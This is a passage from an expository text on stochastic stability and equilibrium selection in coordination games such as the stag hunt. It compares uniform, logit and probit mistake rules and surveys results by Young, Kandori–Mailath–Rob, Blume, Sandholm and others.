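A state is stochastically stable if its share of time stays above zero as the noise level goes to zero. In the stag hunt, all-Hare is the only such state, and its share goes to 100%. *Social Coordination and Social Change* (Young 1996) gives an equivalent definition that is closer to the table. For any target below 100%, the population spends at least that share of its time in the stochastically stable states if the noise level is low enough.

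The idea goes back to Foster and Young. Biologists already had the evolutionarily stable strategy, one that does better than any alternative as long as only a few individuals play the alternative. In the stag hunt, Stag and Hare both pass that test, and all-Stag and all-Hare are both attractors, meaning that a population that starts close enough to either one ends up there. Foster and Young showed that their concept differs from both evolutionary stability and being an attractor. The older concepts concern recovery from one small disturbance. If disturbances never stop, many will sometimes coincide, and then it matters how many the population can recover from at once.

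Their noise disturbed the population as a whole. Imhof describes the paper as apparently the first to add continuous random shocks to the replicator model, in which strategies with above-average payoffs spread. The 1993 papers instead put the noise into individual agents' choices, which makes it possible to count mistakes.

### Counting instead of calculating

The product formula requires a population that moves one step at a time, but counting mistakes does not. Blume (1995), in *Population Games*, explains why counting works by considering only visits to all-Hare and all-Stag. Let u be the probability that a population at all-Hare reaches all-Stag before returning to all-Hare, and let v be the probability of the reverse. Trips in the two directions must alternate, so they are equally frequent in the long run, and the time at all-Stag divided by the time at all-Hare is u/v.

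Every route from all-Hare to all-Stag includes at least 67 mistakes, and some include exactly 67, so u shrinks in proportion to ε⁶⁷ when ε is small. Similarly, v shrinks in proportion to ε³⁴, so u/v shrinks in proportion to ε³³. Halving the noise level then makes all-Stag about 8.6 billion times rarer relative to all-Hare. Other details of the routes, such as their number and which agents err, affect only the constant factors, which cannot offset the difference in exponents once ε is small enough.

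For example, it does not matter in the limit of rare mistakes whether mistakes favour one strategy. Suppose that an agent who ignores the payoffs picks Stag nine times out of ten, instead of tossing a fair coin. If agents ignore the payoffs in 20% of revisions, the population spends about 300,000 times as long around all-Stag as around all-Hare. At 10%, it spends about 1,500 times as long around all-Hare as around all-Stag, and at 1%, about 10³⁵ times as long. Blume points out that the selected strategy is the same for every such bias, unless agents never choose one of the strategies by mistake. In that case, a population could never leave the other strategy once everyone played it.

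Blume also computed a game with 100 agents in which one strategy is the best response once about 40% play it. The two humps were roughly the same height when agents trembled 17% of the time. When they trembled 10% of the time, the hump at the risk-dominant end was 20,000 times as high as the other. Counting mistakes is exact only in the limit as trembles become rare, so a population with moderate noise can behave quite differently.

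The number of mistakes needed can depend on the revision schedule. If all 101 hunters revise at once, leaving all-Hare takes 68 mistakes, because a population with 67 on Stag goes back to Hare. Leaving all-Stag still takes 34, so the schedule does not change which strategy mistakes select.

### What the papers of 1993 proved

Kandori, Mailath and Rob studied a finite population in which the strategy with the higher current payoff gains players, but mutations can occur in every period. The usual test of an equilibrium, by contrast, considers only a single mutation. They called the states that survive repeated mutations "long-run equilibria". For symmetric two-player games with two strategies, in which both players gain by matching, they proved that a large population ends up playing the risk-dominant strategy.

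The threshold x* explains the result because it determines how many mistakes it takes to leave each state. In a population of N agents, leaving all-B takes about x*N mistakes and leaving all-A takes about (1 − x*)N. Leaving all-B therefore takes more mistakes exactly when x* is above one half, which is when B is risk-dominant. The population must be large because mistakes come in whole numbers, and in a small population rounding can make the two counts equal. With two hunters, for example, it takes one mistake to leave all-Hare and one to leave all-Stag, so neither is harder to leave.

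The payoff-dominant strategy wins if both strategies have the same worst payoff. Suppose a hare hunter, like a stag hunter, goes home with nothing unless the partner makes the same choice. The worst payoff is then 0 for both strategies, the threshold falls from 2/3 to 2/5, and mistakes select Stag. Hare wins the original game because it is safer.

Young reached nearly the same conclusion from different assumptions. In each period a few players, drawn at random from a large population, play the game once. Each sees only a sample from the record of past play, not what everyone is doing now, and chooses the best response to that sample.

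Even without mistakes, behaviour in this model is random, because two agents can draw different samples from the same record and choose different strategies. Young proved that in a large class of games, including coordination games, play settles on a pure equilibrium with probability one. When the sample is small enough relative to the record, successive players can by chance keep drawing the same few past plays, respond to them in the same way, and fill the record with one strategy. Every possible sample is then the same, and the population has a convention.

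If people occasionally make mistakes or experiment, society switches from one convention to another now and then. Suppose hunters sample ten past plays and choose Stag only if they see at least seven Stags. Then it takes seven mistakes to move hunters away from an all-Hare record, but only four to move them away from an all-Stag record. These numbers depend on the size of the sample, not the population, but the comparison still favours Hare.

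In two-player games with two strategies, Young found that the stochastically stable equilibria are essentially the risk-dominant ones. In larger games, a stochastically stable equilibrium need not be risk-dominant, and finding the stable equilibria takes more than one comparison. Young's general theorem uses arrows between conventions, each with a resistance equal to the number of mistakes the move takes. A convention's total is the smallest sum of resistances over any set of arrows that leads to it from all the others. The conventions with the lowest total are stochastically stable. With two conventions, only one arrow leads to each, so all-Hare has a total of 34 and all-Stag a total of 67.

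Young's 1996 paper works through an example with three strategies. A couple can agree that the man owns the property, that the woman owns it, or that they own it jointly. A sole owner gets 5 and the other partner 1, joint owners get 3 each, and couples who propose different arrangements get nothing. Suppose the convention is that women own everything. If a quarter of women propose joint ownership by mistake, a man expects 3/4 from proposing it too (a one-in-four chance of 3) and 3/4 from keeping to the convention (a three-in-four chance of 1). Mistakes by a quarter of the women can therefore lead men to switch to joint ownership. If the women mistakenly propose sole ownership by men, which would give a man 5, a sixth of them are enough.

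Leaving joint ownership is harder because both partners do fairly well under it, so 3/8 of one sex must make mistakes. The smallest total for reaching joint ownership from the other two conventions is 5/12, with one convention moving to the other (1/6) and that one moving to joint ownership (1/4). The smallest total for reaching either kind of sole ownership is 3/8 + 1/6 = 13/24. Because 5/12 is smaller, joint ownership is stochastically stable. Everyone in this model can revise and err in the same period, so the population can jump from any state to any other in one move, and the step-by-step formula would not apply.

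Researchers still use the method. *Symbiosis emergence and abandonment in nature* (2025) models symbiosis as a coordination game whose outcome depends on the starting state unless there are mutations. It uses the radius of a state, which is the minimum number of mutations needed to leave the region from which best responses lead back to that state. In the stag hunt, the radius is 67 for all-Hare and 34 for all-Stag. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) also compares how hard it is to escape each of two equilibria, but its measure can give some mistakes more weight than others.

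### Games with only one resting outcome

In the fishing example, ignoring the catch limit is always the best response, so a revising boat ignores it with probability 0.95, whatever the others do. Once every boat has revised at least once, each has a 5% chance of respecting the limit, independently of the others. On average, about five of the 101 boats respect it, so the fleet stays near the outcome it would reach without mistakes, where every boat ignores the limit. The fleet is exactly at that outcome only 0.6% of the time.

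These are the same numbers as for the stag hunt near all-Hare. Hare is the best response below the threshold, so a population that almost never reaches the threshold behaves as if Hare always had the higher payoff.

Mistakes disturb the cable game even less. Without them, 67 of the 101 drivers end up with a cable. With a 5% chance of a wrong choice, the formula for neighbouring states still applies, except that the factors of 19 and 1/19 change places. The weights now rise all the way up to 67 carriers and fall after it:

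| Drivers with a cable (of 101) | Share of time |
|---|---|
| 65 | 0.9% |
| 66 | 8.8% |
| 67 | 88% |
| 68 | 2.3% |
| 69 | 0.06% |

The population is within one driver of the mixture 99% of the time. A single mistake can move it away from 67 carriers, but it returns quickly because many drivers can correct the mistake. If one carrier wrongly gives up a cable, any of the 35 drivers without one will buy one if drawn, unless they err too. By contrast, when a hunter at all-Hare wrongly switches to Stag, the mistake usually lasts until that hunter is drawn again, which takes 101 draws on average.

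## Does the selected strategy depend on how mistakes are made?

It does if agents may err at any rate in any state, since one pattern of rare mistakes then keeps the population on Hare and another keeps it on Stag. If a larger loss never makes a mistake more likely, the risk-dominant strategy is selected in any coordination game where agents meet at random in pairs, whichever rule they follow. But when payoffs are nonlinear in the population state, two reasonable rules can favour opposite strategies in the same game.

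A choice rule selects a strategy if the state in which everyone plays it is the only stochastically stable one.

### How to make either strategy win

Uniform mistakes select Hare because leaving all-Hare takes 67 mistakes, leaving all-Stag takes 34, and all mistakes are equally likely. In *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, Bergin and Lipman (1996) let the mistake rate vary with the state. If hunters choose wrongly with a small probability δ when Hare is the best response, but only with probability δ² when Stag is, the 67 mistakes needed to leave all-Hare have a joint probability of the order of δ⁶⁷, and the 34 needed to leave all-Stag have one of the order of δ⁶⁸. All-Stag is now harder to leave, and as δ goes to zero the population spends nearly all its time there. With δ at 1%, it spends about 70 times as long around all-Stag as around all-Hare.

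If hunters instead err with probability δ^(67/34) when Stag is the best response, the two states are equally hard to leave, and in the limit the population spends half its time in each.

Without mistakes, a population at all-Hare or all-Stag stays there, so a stationary distribution can divide its weight between the two in any proportion. Bergin and Lipman proved that for every such division, some pattern of small mistake rates gives long-run shares close to it. Knowing only that agents sometimes make mistakes therefore doesn't rule out either strategy. They concluded that researchers need criteria for which patterns of mistakes are reasonable.

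The construction works only if one mistake rate shrinks much faster than the other. A bias of fixed size has no effect in the limit, as with the agents who picked Stag nine times out of ten when they ignored the payoffs. Blume (1994), in *How Noise Matters*, showed that it also makes no difference in the limit if players of one strategy revise more often than players of the other.

### Mistakes that depend on the loss

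The hunters in Bergin and Lipman's kind of example behave strangely, because they make the more harmful mistake more often. A hunter who faces no Stag players would lose 2 by choosing Stag, and makes that mistake once in 100 choices. A hunter who faces 67 Stag players would lose only 0.01 by choosing Hare, but makes that mistake once in 10,000 choices.

Van Damme and Weibull (2002), in *Evolution in Games with Endogenous Mistake Probabilities*, replied to the objection by letting agents decide how hard to try to avoid mistakes. Care takes effort, so agents take more care where a mistake would lose them more. In the stag hunt, a mistake loses 2 at all-Hare and 1 at all-Stag, so agents err less at all-Hare, which gives Hare a further advantage. *Evolution with Endogenous Mutations* (2005) argues that this result arises because agents consider losses when they set their mistake rates, not because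 care takes effort.

A more general reply is to study every rule under which larger losses do not make mistakes more likely. Blume developed this approach, and Sandholm (2010), in *Orders of limits for stationary distributions, stochastic dominance, and stochastic stability*, completed it for games with two strategies. Let d be the payoff that an agent loses by choosing the worse strategy. Under many rules, the probability of that mistake shrinks roughly like exp(−c(d)/η) as the noise level η goes to zero. The number c(d) is the cost of the mistake. Formally,

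c(d) = −lim η log(probability of a mistake that loses d), as η goes to 0

The loss from a mistake is the payoff a player gives up by making it, while the cost measures how fast the mistake becomes rare as noise decreases. The three most common rules relate loss and cost in different ways.

Under the uniform-mistake rule, every mistake has the same probability, which we can write as exp(−1/η). The cost is therefore 1 for any loss.

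Under the logit rule, an agent makes a mistake that lowers its payoff by d with probability 1/(1 + exp(d/η)). When η is small, this is close to exp(−d/η), so the mistake's resistance is d.

Under the probit rule, an agent perceives each payoff with a separate random error, drawn from a normal distribution with variance η, and chooses whichever strategy looks better. The agent chooses the worse strategy if the difference between the two errors exceeds the payoff gap d. That difference has variance 2η, so the probability of a mistake shrinks like exp(−d²/(4η)) as η approaches zero, and the cost is d²/4. The logit rule also follows from errors in perceived payoffs, but they come from a distribution in which large errors are more common.

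The table gives the probability of a mistake in the stag hunt under each rule, with 5% uniform mistakes and η = 0.25 for the other two.

| Others on Stag (of 100) | Loss from a mistake | Uniform | Logit | Probit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5% | 0.03% | 0.2% |
| 50 | 0.50 | 5% | 12% | 24% |
| 66 | 0.02 | 5% | 48% | 49% |
| 100 | 1 | 5% | 1.8% | 7.9% |

Sandholm calls a rule a noisy best-response rule if the probability of a choice depends only on the payoff difference and the cost of the choice meets four conditions: it exists for every possible loss, never falls as the loss grows, is zero for a switch to the better strategy, and is positive for a switch to the worse one. Uniform mistakes, logit and probit all qualify. The hunters who err with probabilities δ and δ² don't, because the cost of their mistakes falls from 2 to 1 as the loss grows from 0.01 to 0.02.

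### What decides the outcome

The formula that compares neighbouring population states works for all these rules. With m Stag players,

μ(m + 1)/μ(m) = (101 − m)/(m + 1) × (probability of choosing Stag)/(probability of choosing Hare)

where both probabilities are for an agent who faces m Stag players. As before, the counting fractions cancel when we multiply the ratios to compare all-Stag with all-Hare. If Hare is the best response to m, choosing Stag is the mistake, and the remaining fraction is about exp(−c/η). If Stag is the best response, the fraction is about exp(+c/η). So the time at all-Stag divided by the time at all-Hare is roughly

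exp((cost of leaving all-Stag − cost of leaving all-Hare)/η)

where the cost of leaving a state is the sum of the costs of the mistakes on the way to the threshold. For uniform mistakes, this sum is the number of mistakes. For logit it is the total payoff that the erring agents give up.

| Rule | Cost of a mistake that loses d | Cost of leaving all-Hare | Cost of leaving all-Stag |
|---|---|---|---|
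| Uniform | 1 | 67 | 34 |
| Logit | d | 67.7 | 17.2 |
| Probit | d²/4 | 22.7 | 2.9 |

All three rules select Hare. The rows use different scales, so values can be compared only within a row. Logit with η = 0.25 also keeps the population closer to all-Hare than uniform mistakes do, because a mistake there loses so much payoff. The population is entirely Hare about 97% of the time under logit, compared with 0.6% under 5% uniform mistakes.

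In a large population, we can replace the sum with an integral over all states. Define the signed cost of a state as +c if A is the best response there and −c if B is, where c is the cost of a mistake at that state. The quantity that decides selection is

I = ∫₀¹ (signed cost at x) dx

The rule selects A if I is positive and B if it is negative. For the stag hunt, I is −1/3 under uniform mistakes, −1/2 under logit and −7/36 under probit. Under logit, the signed cost is the payoff advantage D(x), so I is the potential at all-A minus the potential at all-B, up to a scale factor. The potential function that guarantees convergence without mistakes therefore also determines the equilibrium selected under logit mistakes.

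### Why straight-line payoffs settle the matter

In the stag hunt, D(x) = 3x − 2 is a straight line that crosses zero at 2/3. Two states at the same distance on either side of this threshold have equal losses. For example, Hare earns 0.5 more at 1/2, and Stag earns 0.5 more at 5/6. Equal losses have equal costs, so the signed costs cancel under any noisy best-response rule. This cancellation leaves only the states below 1/3 in the integral. Hare earns between 1 and 2 more than Stag at those states, so the integral is negative and every noisy best-response rule selects Hare.

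The same pairing works with exactly 101 agents. An agent who faces 67 Stag players loses 0.01 by making a mistake, and one who faces 66 loses 0.02. The losses are 0.04 at 68 Stag players and 0.05 at 65. In all 34 such pairs, a mistake below the threshold causes the larger loss, so its cost is at least as high. The other 33 states below the threshold are unpaired, and all of them favour Hare.

When agents meet at random in pairs, D is a straight line, so the side with more states is also the side where the advantage grows larger. Every noisy best-response rule therefore selects the risk-dominant strategy in a large population.

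Blume identified the symmetry behind this argument. A rule is skew-symmetric if the odds of choosing one strategy over the other depend only on their payoff difference, not on their names. Such rules always select the risk-dominant strategy in two-player coordination games, provided that the population is large enough. Blume also proved the converse, that any rule without this symmetry selects the other strategy in some coordination game. We can find such a game by setting its threshold so close to one half that even a slight bias in the rule changes which strategy it selects. The stag hunt requires a much larger bias. A modified logit rule would have to be about four times as sensitive to payoff losses for mistakes away from Stag as for mistakes away from Hare before it selected Stag.

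Blume gives an example of how such a bias could arise. Agents see one strategy's payoff exactly but misread the other's, and as the noise falls, large errors in one direction become rare much faster than large errors in the other. The errors average zero and vanish with the noise level, yet the population can still end up on the risk-dominated strategy. This can't happen if agents misread both payoffs with independent errors from the same distribution.

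### A stag hunt with curved payoffs

Suppose catching a stag takes three hunters. An agent who plays Stag then needs two partners who do the same. If the payoff for success is s, Stag pays s·x² on average, while Hare still pays 2. Sandholm uses this game to show how the three rules can disagree. The threshold is √(2/s), and the integrals from x = 0 to x = 1 are

- uniform mistakes: 1 − 2√(2/s)
- logit: s/3 − 2
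- probit: s²/20 − s/3 + 1 − (16/15)√(2/s)

As s rises, the integral turns from negative to positive, and the selected strategy switches to Stag, at about s = 5.37 under probit, at s = 6 under logit and at s = 8 under uniform mistakes.

| s | Threshold | Uniform | Logit | Probit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.63 | Hare (−0.27) | Hare (−0.33) | Hare (−0.09) |
| 5.75 | 0.59 | Hare (−0.18) | Hare (−0.08) | Stag (+0.11) |
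| 7 | 0.53 | Hare (−0.07) | Stag (+0.33) | Stag (+0.55) |
| 8.5 | 0.49 | Stag (+0.03) | Stag (+0.83) | Stag (+1.26) |

With s = 7 and 101 agents, Hare is the best response to 53 or fewer Stag players, so leaving all-Hare takes 54 mistakes and leaving all-Stag takes 47. Uniform mistakes therefore select Hare. But logit choice selects Stag, because the 54 mistakes lose about 72 in total payoff, while the 47 lose about 107. A hunter who wrongly chooses Hare when everyone else plays Stag gives up 5, compared with 2 for a hunter who wrongly chooses Stag when everyone else plays Hare.

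Sandholm computed the stationary distributions for 100 agents at s = 7. With 5% uniform mistakes, the population spends nearly all its time in states where at least 88 agents play Hare. Under logit with η = 0.25, it spends virtually all its time with all 100 playing Stag. Both rules approximate exact best response when the noise is low, and over any short period the two populations could look similar. Their long-run behaviour differs because it depends on the relative probabilities of two very unlikely events, and small differences between the rules multiply over dozens of mistakes.

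Sandholm compares leaving an equilibrium to swimming upstream. The distance is the number of mistakes needed to leave, and the current is how unlikely each mistake is. Under uniform mistakes, all mistakes are equally likely, so only their number matters. Under logit, a mistake is less likely when it loses more payoff, so an equilibrium that takes fewer mistakes to leave can still be harder to leave. Probit gives the most weight to large losses, so it is the first of the three rules to select Stag as s rises.

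Blume had found the same disagreement between logit and uniform mistakes in another game with quadratic payoffs. Logit does not always fall between uniform mistakes and probit, however. In one of Sandholm's games, B's payoff is 7 higher than A's when less than 1/9 of the population plays A, 1 higher from there up to the threshold at 2/3, and 4.1 lower above it. Uniform mistakes and probit both select B, and logit selects A. Uniform mistakes favour B because it is the best response over more states, and probit favours B because it gives so much weight to the loss of 7.

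### When every rule agrees

Sandholm identified the games in which the choice of rule makes no difference. For any number a ≥ 0, a strategy's share is the fraction of states in which it pays more than the other strategy by more than a. A strategy is stochastically dominant if its share is at least as large as the other's for every a. Risk dominance compares the shares only at a = 0. Sandholm proved that in a coordination game, every noisy best-response rule selects a strategy that is both stochastically dominant and strictly risk-dominant. If a strategy isn't stochastically dominant, some rule selects the other one.

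A cost function never falls as the loss grows, so we can build it from steps, each of which adds a constant to the cost of every mistake that loses more than some amount a. A step's contribution to the integral is proportional to the share of states in which A is ahead by more than a, minus the share in which B is ahead by more than a. If A is stochastically dominant, no step contributes a negative amount, so the integral can't be negative. If A has the smaller share at even one value of a, the integral is negative for a rule whose cost function comes almost entirely from that step.

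The curved stag hunt at s = 5 shows what the theorem adds. All three common rules select Hare there, but Hare isn't stochastically dominant:

| Advantage greater than | Hare ahead | Stag ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% of states | 37% of states |
| 1 | 45% | 23% |
| 2 | none | 11% |

Hare's payoff never exceeds Stag's by more than 2, while Stag's exceeds Hare's by up to 3. Suppose agents take special care to avoid large losses, so that a mistake has a cost of 4 when it loses more than 2 and a cost of 1 otherwise. The integral is then about +0.05, and the population selects Stag. For this family of games, Hare is stochastically dominant only when s is at most 4, and Stag only when s is at least 8. Between 4 and 8, we can't predict where the population will spend its time without knowing how agents err, even when three popular rules agree.

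In games with straight-line payoffs, the strategy that is ahead in more states is also ahead by more than a in more states, for every a up to its largest advantage. Risk dominance and stochastic dominance therefore coincide. Blume's earlier paper also covers some curved games. Every skew-symmetric rule selects A if A's threshold is at most one half, its advantage rises at an increasing rate as more agents play it, and its advantage when everyone plays A is larger than B's advantage when everyone plays B. Stag meets these conditions in the curved stag hunt when s is above 8.

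The theorem also assumes that one randomly drawn agent revises at a time and that every agent compares payoffs against the whole population. Its prediction concerns the limit in which noise vanishes and the population grows. Sandholm proved that for noisy best-response rules, taking these limits in either order or together gives the same answer. The order could have mattered in principle, because letting noise vanish first emphasizes how rare mistakes are, while letting the population grow first emphasizes how many agents choose independently. He also proved a stronger result, that the integral up to x determines how fast the weight of every state x shrinks.

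The theorem also requires a coordination game with a single threshold. With more thresholds, the three common rules can each pick a different outcome in one game. Sandholm gives an example in which A's payoff advantage changes sign three times:

| Share playing A | Payoff advantage of A |
|---|---|
| below 5/9 | −1 |
| 5/9 to 2/3 | +6 |
| 2/3 to 8/9 | −3 |
| above 8/9 | +5 |

A population that starts between 5/9 and 8/9 settles at 2/3 when nobody makes mistakes. Uniform mistakes select all-B, logit mistakes select the mixture at 2/3, and probit mistakes select all-A.

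With more than two strategies, it can also matter which mistake an agent makes. Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2018), in *Positive feedback in coordination games*, studied a bargaining game under logit choice. When agents experiment only with demands that would benefit them if everyone adopted the new convention, the population ends up with a more equal division than under ordinary logit mistakes.

### Agents who follow different rules

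So far all agents have followed the same rule. If one hunter errs uniformly and another follows logit, the number of Stag players no longer fully describes the population, because it also matters which agents play Stag. Blume handled this by comparing the mixed population with an imaginary one. To show that A is selected, he gave every imaginary agent the same rule, chosen so that switching to A is at least as hard, and switching to B at least as easy, as for any real agent. If A is selected in the imaginary population, it must also be selected in the real one. This proves that if every skew-symmetric rule selects A on its own for the given payoffs, any mixture of those rules does too.

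Newton (2018), in *Building Stable Conventions*, gives a condition that can be checked one agent at a time. In the stag hunt, it compares a Hare player who faces k Stag players with a Stag player who faces at least k Hare players. The first loses 2 − 0.03k by switching. The second loses at most 1 − 0.03k, and may gain. Under any rule where larger losses don't make mistakes more likely, the first player is no more likely to switch than the second. In Newton's terms, the rule is asymmetric towards Hare.

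Peski (2010) proved that if a whole population's behaviour is asymmetric towards a strategy, the state where everyone plays it is stochastically stable. Newton showed that the population's behaviour has this property when every rule its agents use is asymmetric towards that strategy. This holds even if an agent switches between rules, different agents use different rules, or several agents revise at once. The argument also works for small populations, but it doesn't rule out that other states are stochastically stable too.

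Some rules need conditions other than risk dominance. If agents also care about a partner's payoff, the condition also depends on which strategy benefits the partner more, which is Stag in the stag hunt. If agents imitate successful neighbours, their rule is asymmetric in favour of a strategy only if that strategy has both the higher payoff when everyone plays it and the higher minimum payoff. Newton's result doesn't settle the stag hunt for imitators, because Stag has the higher payoff when everyone plays it but Hare has the higher minimum. According to Newton, the conditions for a broader family of rules studied by Maruta (2002) combine those for best response with those for imitation.

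*Deep and shallow thinking in the long run* (Nax and Newton, 2021) models agents who differ in how far they think ahead. A level-one agent responds to what others are doing now, a level-two agent responds to what the others would do if they were all level-one agents, and so on. These differences can greatly change behaviour in the short run, and the population may even fail to converge. In the long run, the risk-dominant outcome remains stochastically stable for any mixture of levels, even if levels change over time. However, if some agents choose entirely at random, more than one outcome can be stochastically stable.

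### Agents who care about risk

The hunters have so far valued an uncertain payoff at its average. Real agents may dislike risk or enjoy it. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* gives each agent a risk parameter β and values a random payoff R at

(1/β) log E[exp(βR)]

where E denotes the average. Agents with positive β are risk-seeking, because the exponential gives extra weight to high payoffs. Agents with negative β are risk-averse, and β = 0 gives the ordinary average. If half the population plays Stag, a hunter's average payoff from Stag is 1.5. A hunter with β = 1 values it at 2.36 and prefers it to a certain 2 from Hare. A hunter with β = −1 values it at only 0.64.

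The threshold in the stag hunt is now (e^(2β) − 1)/(e^(3β) − 1). It rises to 0.91 when β = −1 and falls to 0.33 when β = 1. Under uniform mistakes, the population selects Stag once the threshold drops below one half, which happens at β ≈ 0.48. In any coordination game where one strategy is payoff-dominant and the other has the better worst case, a large population selects the payoff-dominant strategy when β is above some cutoff and the safer one when β is below it. This holds under both uniform mistakes and logit. If one strategy has both advantages, the population selects it whatever the agents' attitude to risk.

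Risk attitudes also bend the straight line on which the agreement between the two rules depends. Agents still meet at random in pairs and receive the same payoffs, but they act on the values they attach to those payoffs. For a risk-seeking hunter, the value of Stag rises steeply while few others play it and then flattens out. The two rules therefore have different cutoffs, and logit switches to Stag only at β ≈ 0.72. Between 0.48 and 0.72, uniform mistakes select Stag and logit selects Hare, the reverse of their disagreement in the curved stag hunt.

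Sandholm's theorem implies that some noisy best-response rule selects Hare however risk-seeking the hunters are. Choosing Stag still loses 2 at all-Hare, and choosing Hare still loses 1 at all-Stag, because neither strategy's payoff is uncertain in those states. Hare is therefore ahead by more than 1 in some states, but Stag never is, so Stag is never stochastically dominant. When β is below 0.48, Hare is stochastically dominant and every noisy best-response rule selects it.

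If agents differ in their attitude to risk, they may not all end up playing the same strategy. Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang (2026), in *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games*, studied a population with two groups, each with its own value of β, under uniform mistakes. In their example, the payoff for A is 4 against A and 0 against B, and the payoff for B is 3 against A and 2 against B. The risk-seeking 30% of agents (β = 2) prefer A as soon as about 2% of the population plays it, while the risk-averse 70% (β = −0.5) prefer A only when about 88% do. If the first group plays A and the second plays B, 30% of the population plays A and no agent prefers to switch.

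This split is also the only stochastically stable state. With 100 agents, these are the numbers of mistakes it takes to move into and out of it:

| Move | Mistakes needed |
|---|---|
| From all-B to the split | 3 |
| From the split to all-B | 28 |
| From all-A to the split | 13 |
| From the split to all-A | 58 |

In Young's method of adding up resistances, the split has a total of 16, all-B has 41 and all-A has 61. For large populations, Mohammadi and colleagues derive a simple condition. If the groups have thresholds τ₁ and τ₂, and a share p of agents has the lower threshold τ₁, the split is the unique stochastically stable state when

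2τ₁ < p < 2τ₂ − 1

Such a p exists only if the two thresholds differ by more than one half. Newton's guarantee doesn't apply to this population because the risk-seekers' rule favours A and the risk-averse agents' rule favours B.

At the split, agents earn 1.97 on average, compared with 2 if everyone played B and 4 if everyone played A. All of them would be better off at all-A, even by their own valuation of risk. Mohammadi and colleagues also consider a planner who makes some agents more risk-seeking, which they think is relevant to artificial agents whose designers control how they learn. Changing enough agents by a large enough amount makes all-A the only stable state. Changing a few agents drastically, or nearly all slightly, isn't enough. As the planner changes more agents, the population may first move to a split and only later to all-A.

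## What if mistakes are common, and how long does a switch take?

When everyone meets everyone and mistakes are rare, a large population can stay on the strategy that isn't risk-dominant for a time that grows exponentially with the number of agents. When mistakes are common enough, it moves to the risk-dominant strategy within a few dozen revisions per agent, however many agents there are. In the stag hunt under the logit rule, the switch becomes fast once agents at all-Stag make mistakes about 4% of the time. Common mistakes can also keep a population at a mixture of strategies that rare mistakes would not select, but they don't reverse which of two uniform states is selected unless they are biased towards one strategy.

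### The average motion of a large population

Measure time so that each agent revises once per unit of time on average. Let p(x) be the probability that a revising agent chooses Stag when a share x of the population plays it. The agents who revise in a short interval are a random sample, so a share x of them played Stag before and a share p(x) play it afterwards. On average, the population therefore moves at the rate

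dx/dt = p(x) − x

With 5% uniform mistakes, the probability p(x) that a revising agent chooses Stag is 0.05 when x is below the threshold and 0.95 when x is above it. After an average of three revisions per agent, a population that starts with 60% on Stag has about 8% on Stag, and one that starts with 70% has about 94%.

Sandholm states a theorem that makes this precise. For any fixed length of time and any fixed margin of error, the probability that the population stays within that margin of the curve for the whole period goes to one as the population grows. In a large population, even a short interval contains many revisions, all with nearly the same odds, so the randomness averages out.

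The population can't be guaranteed to stay close to its average motion forever, because mistakes eventually take it to every state. The average motion therefore describes the population over a limited time, while the stationary distribution describes it over the long run.

Binmore and Samuelson (1994), in *Muddling Through*, call these spans the short, medium, long and ultralong run, names from their earlier work, some of it with Vaughan. Suppose 70 of the 101 hunters start on Stag and 5% of choices are wrong. In the short run, about 70 still play Stag. In the medium run the number rises, and in the long run it fluctuates around 96. The starting state stops mattering only in the ultralong run, which the stationary distribution describes. Binmore and Samuelson point out that the "long-run equilibria" of Kandori, Mailath and Rob belong to this last span.

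The ultralong run can take a very long time to arrive. If all 101 hunters start at Stag, they first cross to Hare after an average of about 3 × 10¹⁷ revisions per agent, calculated by adding up the average times of the steps down from Stag. If every hunter revised once a second, that would take about ten billion years.

### Selection at a fixed noise level

The stationary distribution exists at every noise level, so we can ask which state a large population favours without letting the mistake rate go to zero. Sandholm (2006) took this approach in *Simple Formulas for Stationary Distributions and Stochastically Stable States* because real agents probably err often enough for the rate to matter.

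In a large population, the product formula for the stationary distribution takes a simple form. The logarithm of a state's weight relative to all-B, divided by the number of agents, is a sum of two terms, one from the payoffs and one from the number of ways to pick which agents play A. Under the logit rule it is

f(x)/η + h(x)

Here f(x) is the potential, the area under the payoff advantage D between 0 and x. In the stag hunt, f(x) = 1.5x² − 2x. The other term is the entropy,

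h(x) = −x log x − (1 − x) log(1 − x)

which is zero when everyone plays the same strategy and reaches its maximum, log 2 ≈ 0.69, when the population is evenly split.

A very large population spends nearly all its time near the state where the sum is highest. Lower noise gives the potential more weight relative to the entropy. The formula also covers uniform mistakes, where each choice is wrong with probability w. In that case, log((1 − w)/w) replaces 1/η. The potential at x is the length of the range up to x in which A is the best response, minus the length in which B is. For the stag hunt with w = 5%, the sum is highest at x = 0.05, although all-Hare has a higher potential.

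Entropy can change the selected state completely. In an example of Sandholm's, A pays more than B by

D(x) = 81x² − 108x + 203/6

which is positive except between x = 0.503 and x = 0.830. A population without mistakes can therefore rest either at the mixture 0.503 or at all-A. The potential is higher at all-A, but only by about 0.04, while the entropy is 0.69 at the mixture and zero at all-A. The mixture wins when 0.69 is greater than 0.04/η, which means whenever η is above roughly 0.06.

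At a noise level of 0.06, an agent at all-A would lose 6.8 by choosing B, and would do so less than once in 10⁴⁹ choices. But a large population still spends its time at the mixture. Whether noise is low enough for the small-noise prediction to hold depends on the difference in potential between the candidate states, which can be tiny even when the payoffs at stake are large. Sandholm shows that no positive noise level is low enough for every game. For any level, there is a game in which an even split is selected above that level and a state close to all-A below it.

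Two uniform states can't trade places in this way. The entropy is the same at x as at 1 − x, so a comparison between mirror-image states depends only on the potential. If a state near all-A is selected at one noise level, states near all-B are never selected at any other, under either logit or uniform mistakes. In the stag hunt under logit, a state with a Stag majority x has a weight of about

exp(−N(2x − 1)/(2η))

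relative to its mirror image, where N is the number of agents. This is less than one whatever η is. A similar argument shows that if rare mistakes select a mixture, no state further from an even split is selected at a higher noise level.

These results assume that agents who err are equally likely to pick either strategy. But the hunters who picked Stag nine times out of ten when ignoring the payoffs spent most of their time near all-Stag, provided they ignored the payoffs often enough.

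### How the trap at Stag disappears

The average motion stops where p(x) = x. In the stag hunt under logit with η = 0.25, this happens at three states, with 0.03%, 76.5% and 97.6% of agents on Stag. The population returns to the lowest and highest states after a small disturbance. The middle state is a tipping point, and the average motion leads away from it on both sides.

The tipping point is above the threshold of 2/3 because agents often choose the worse strategy when the payoffs are close. When 70% of the population plays Stag, its payoff is 0.1 higher than Hare's, but logit agents still choose Hare 40% of the time. Only 60% of revising agents choose Stag, so its share falls.

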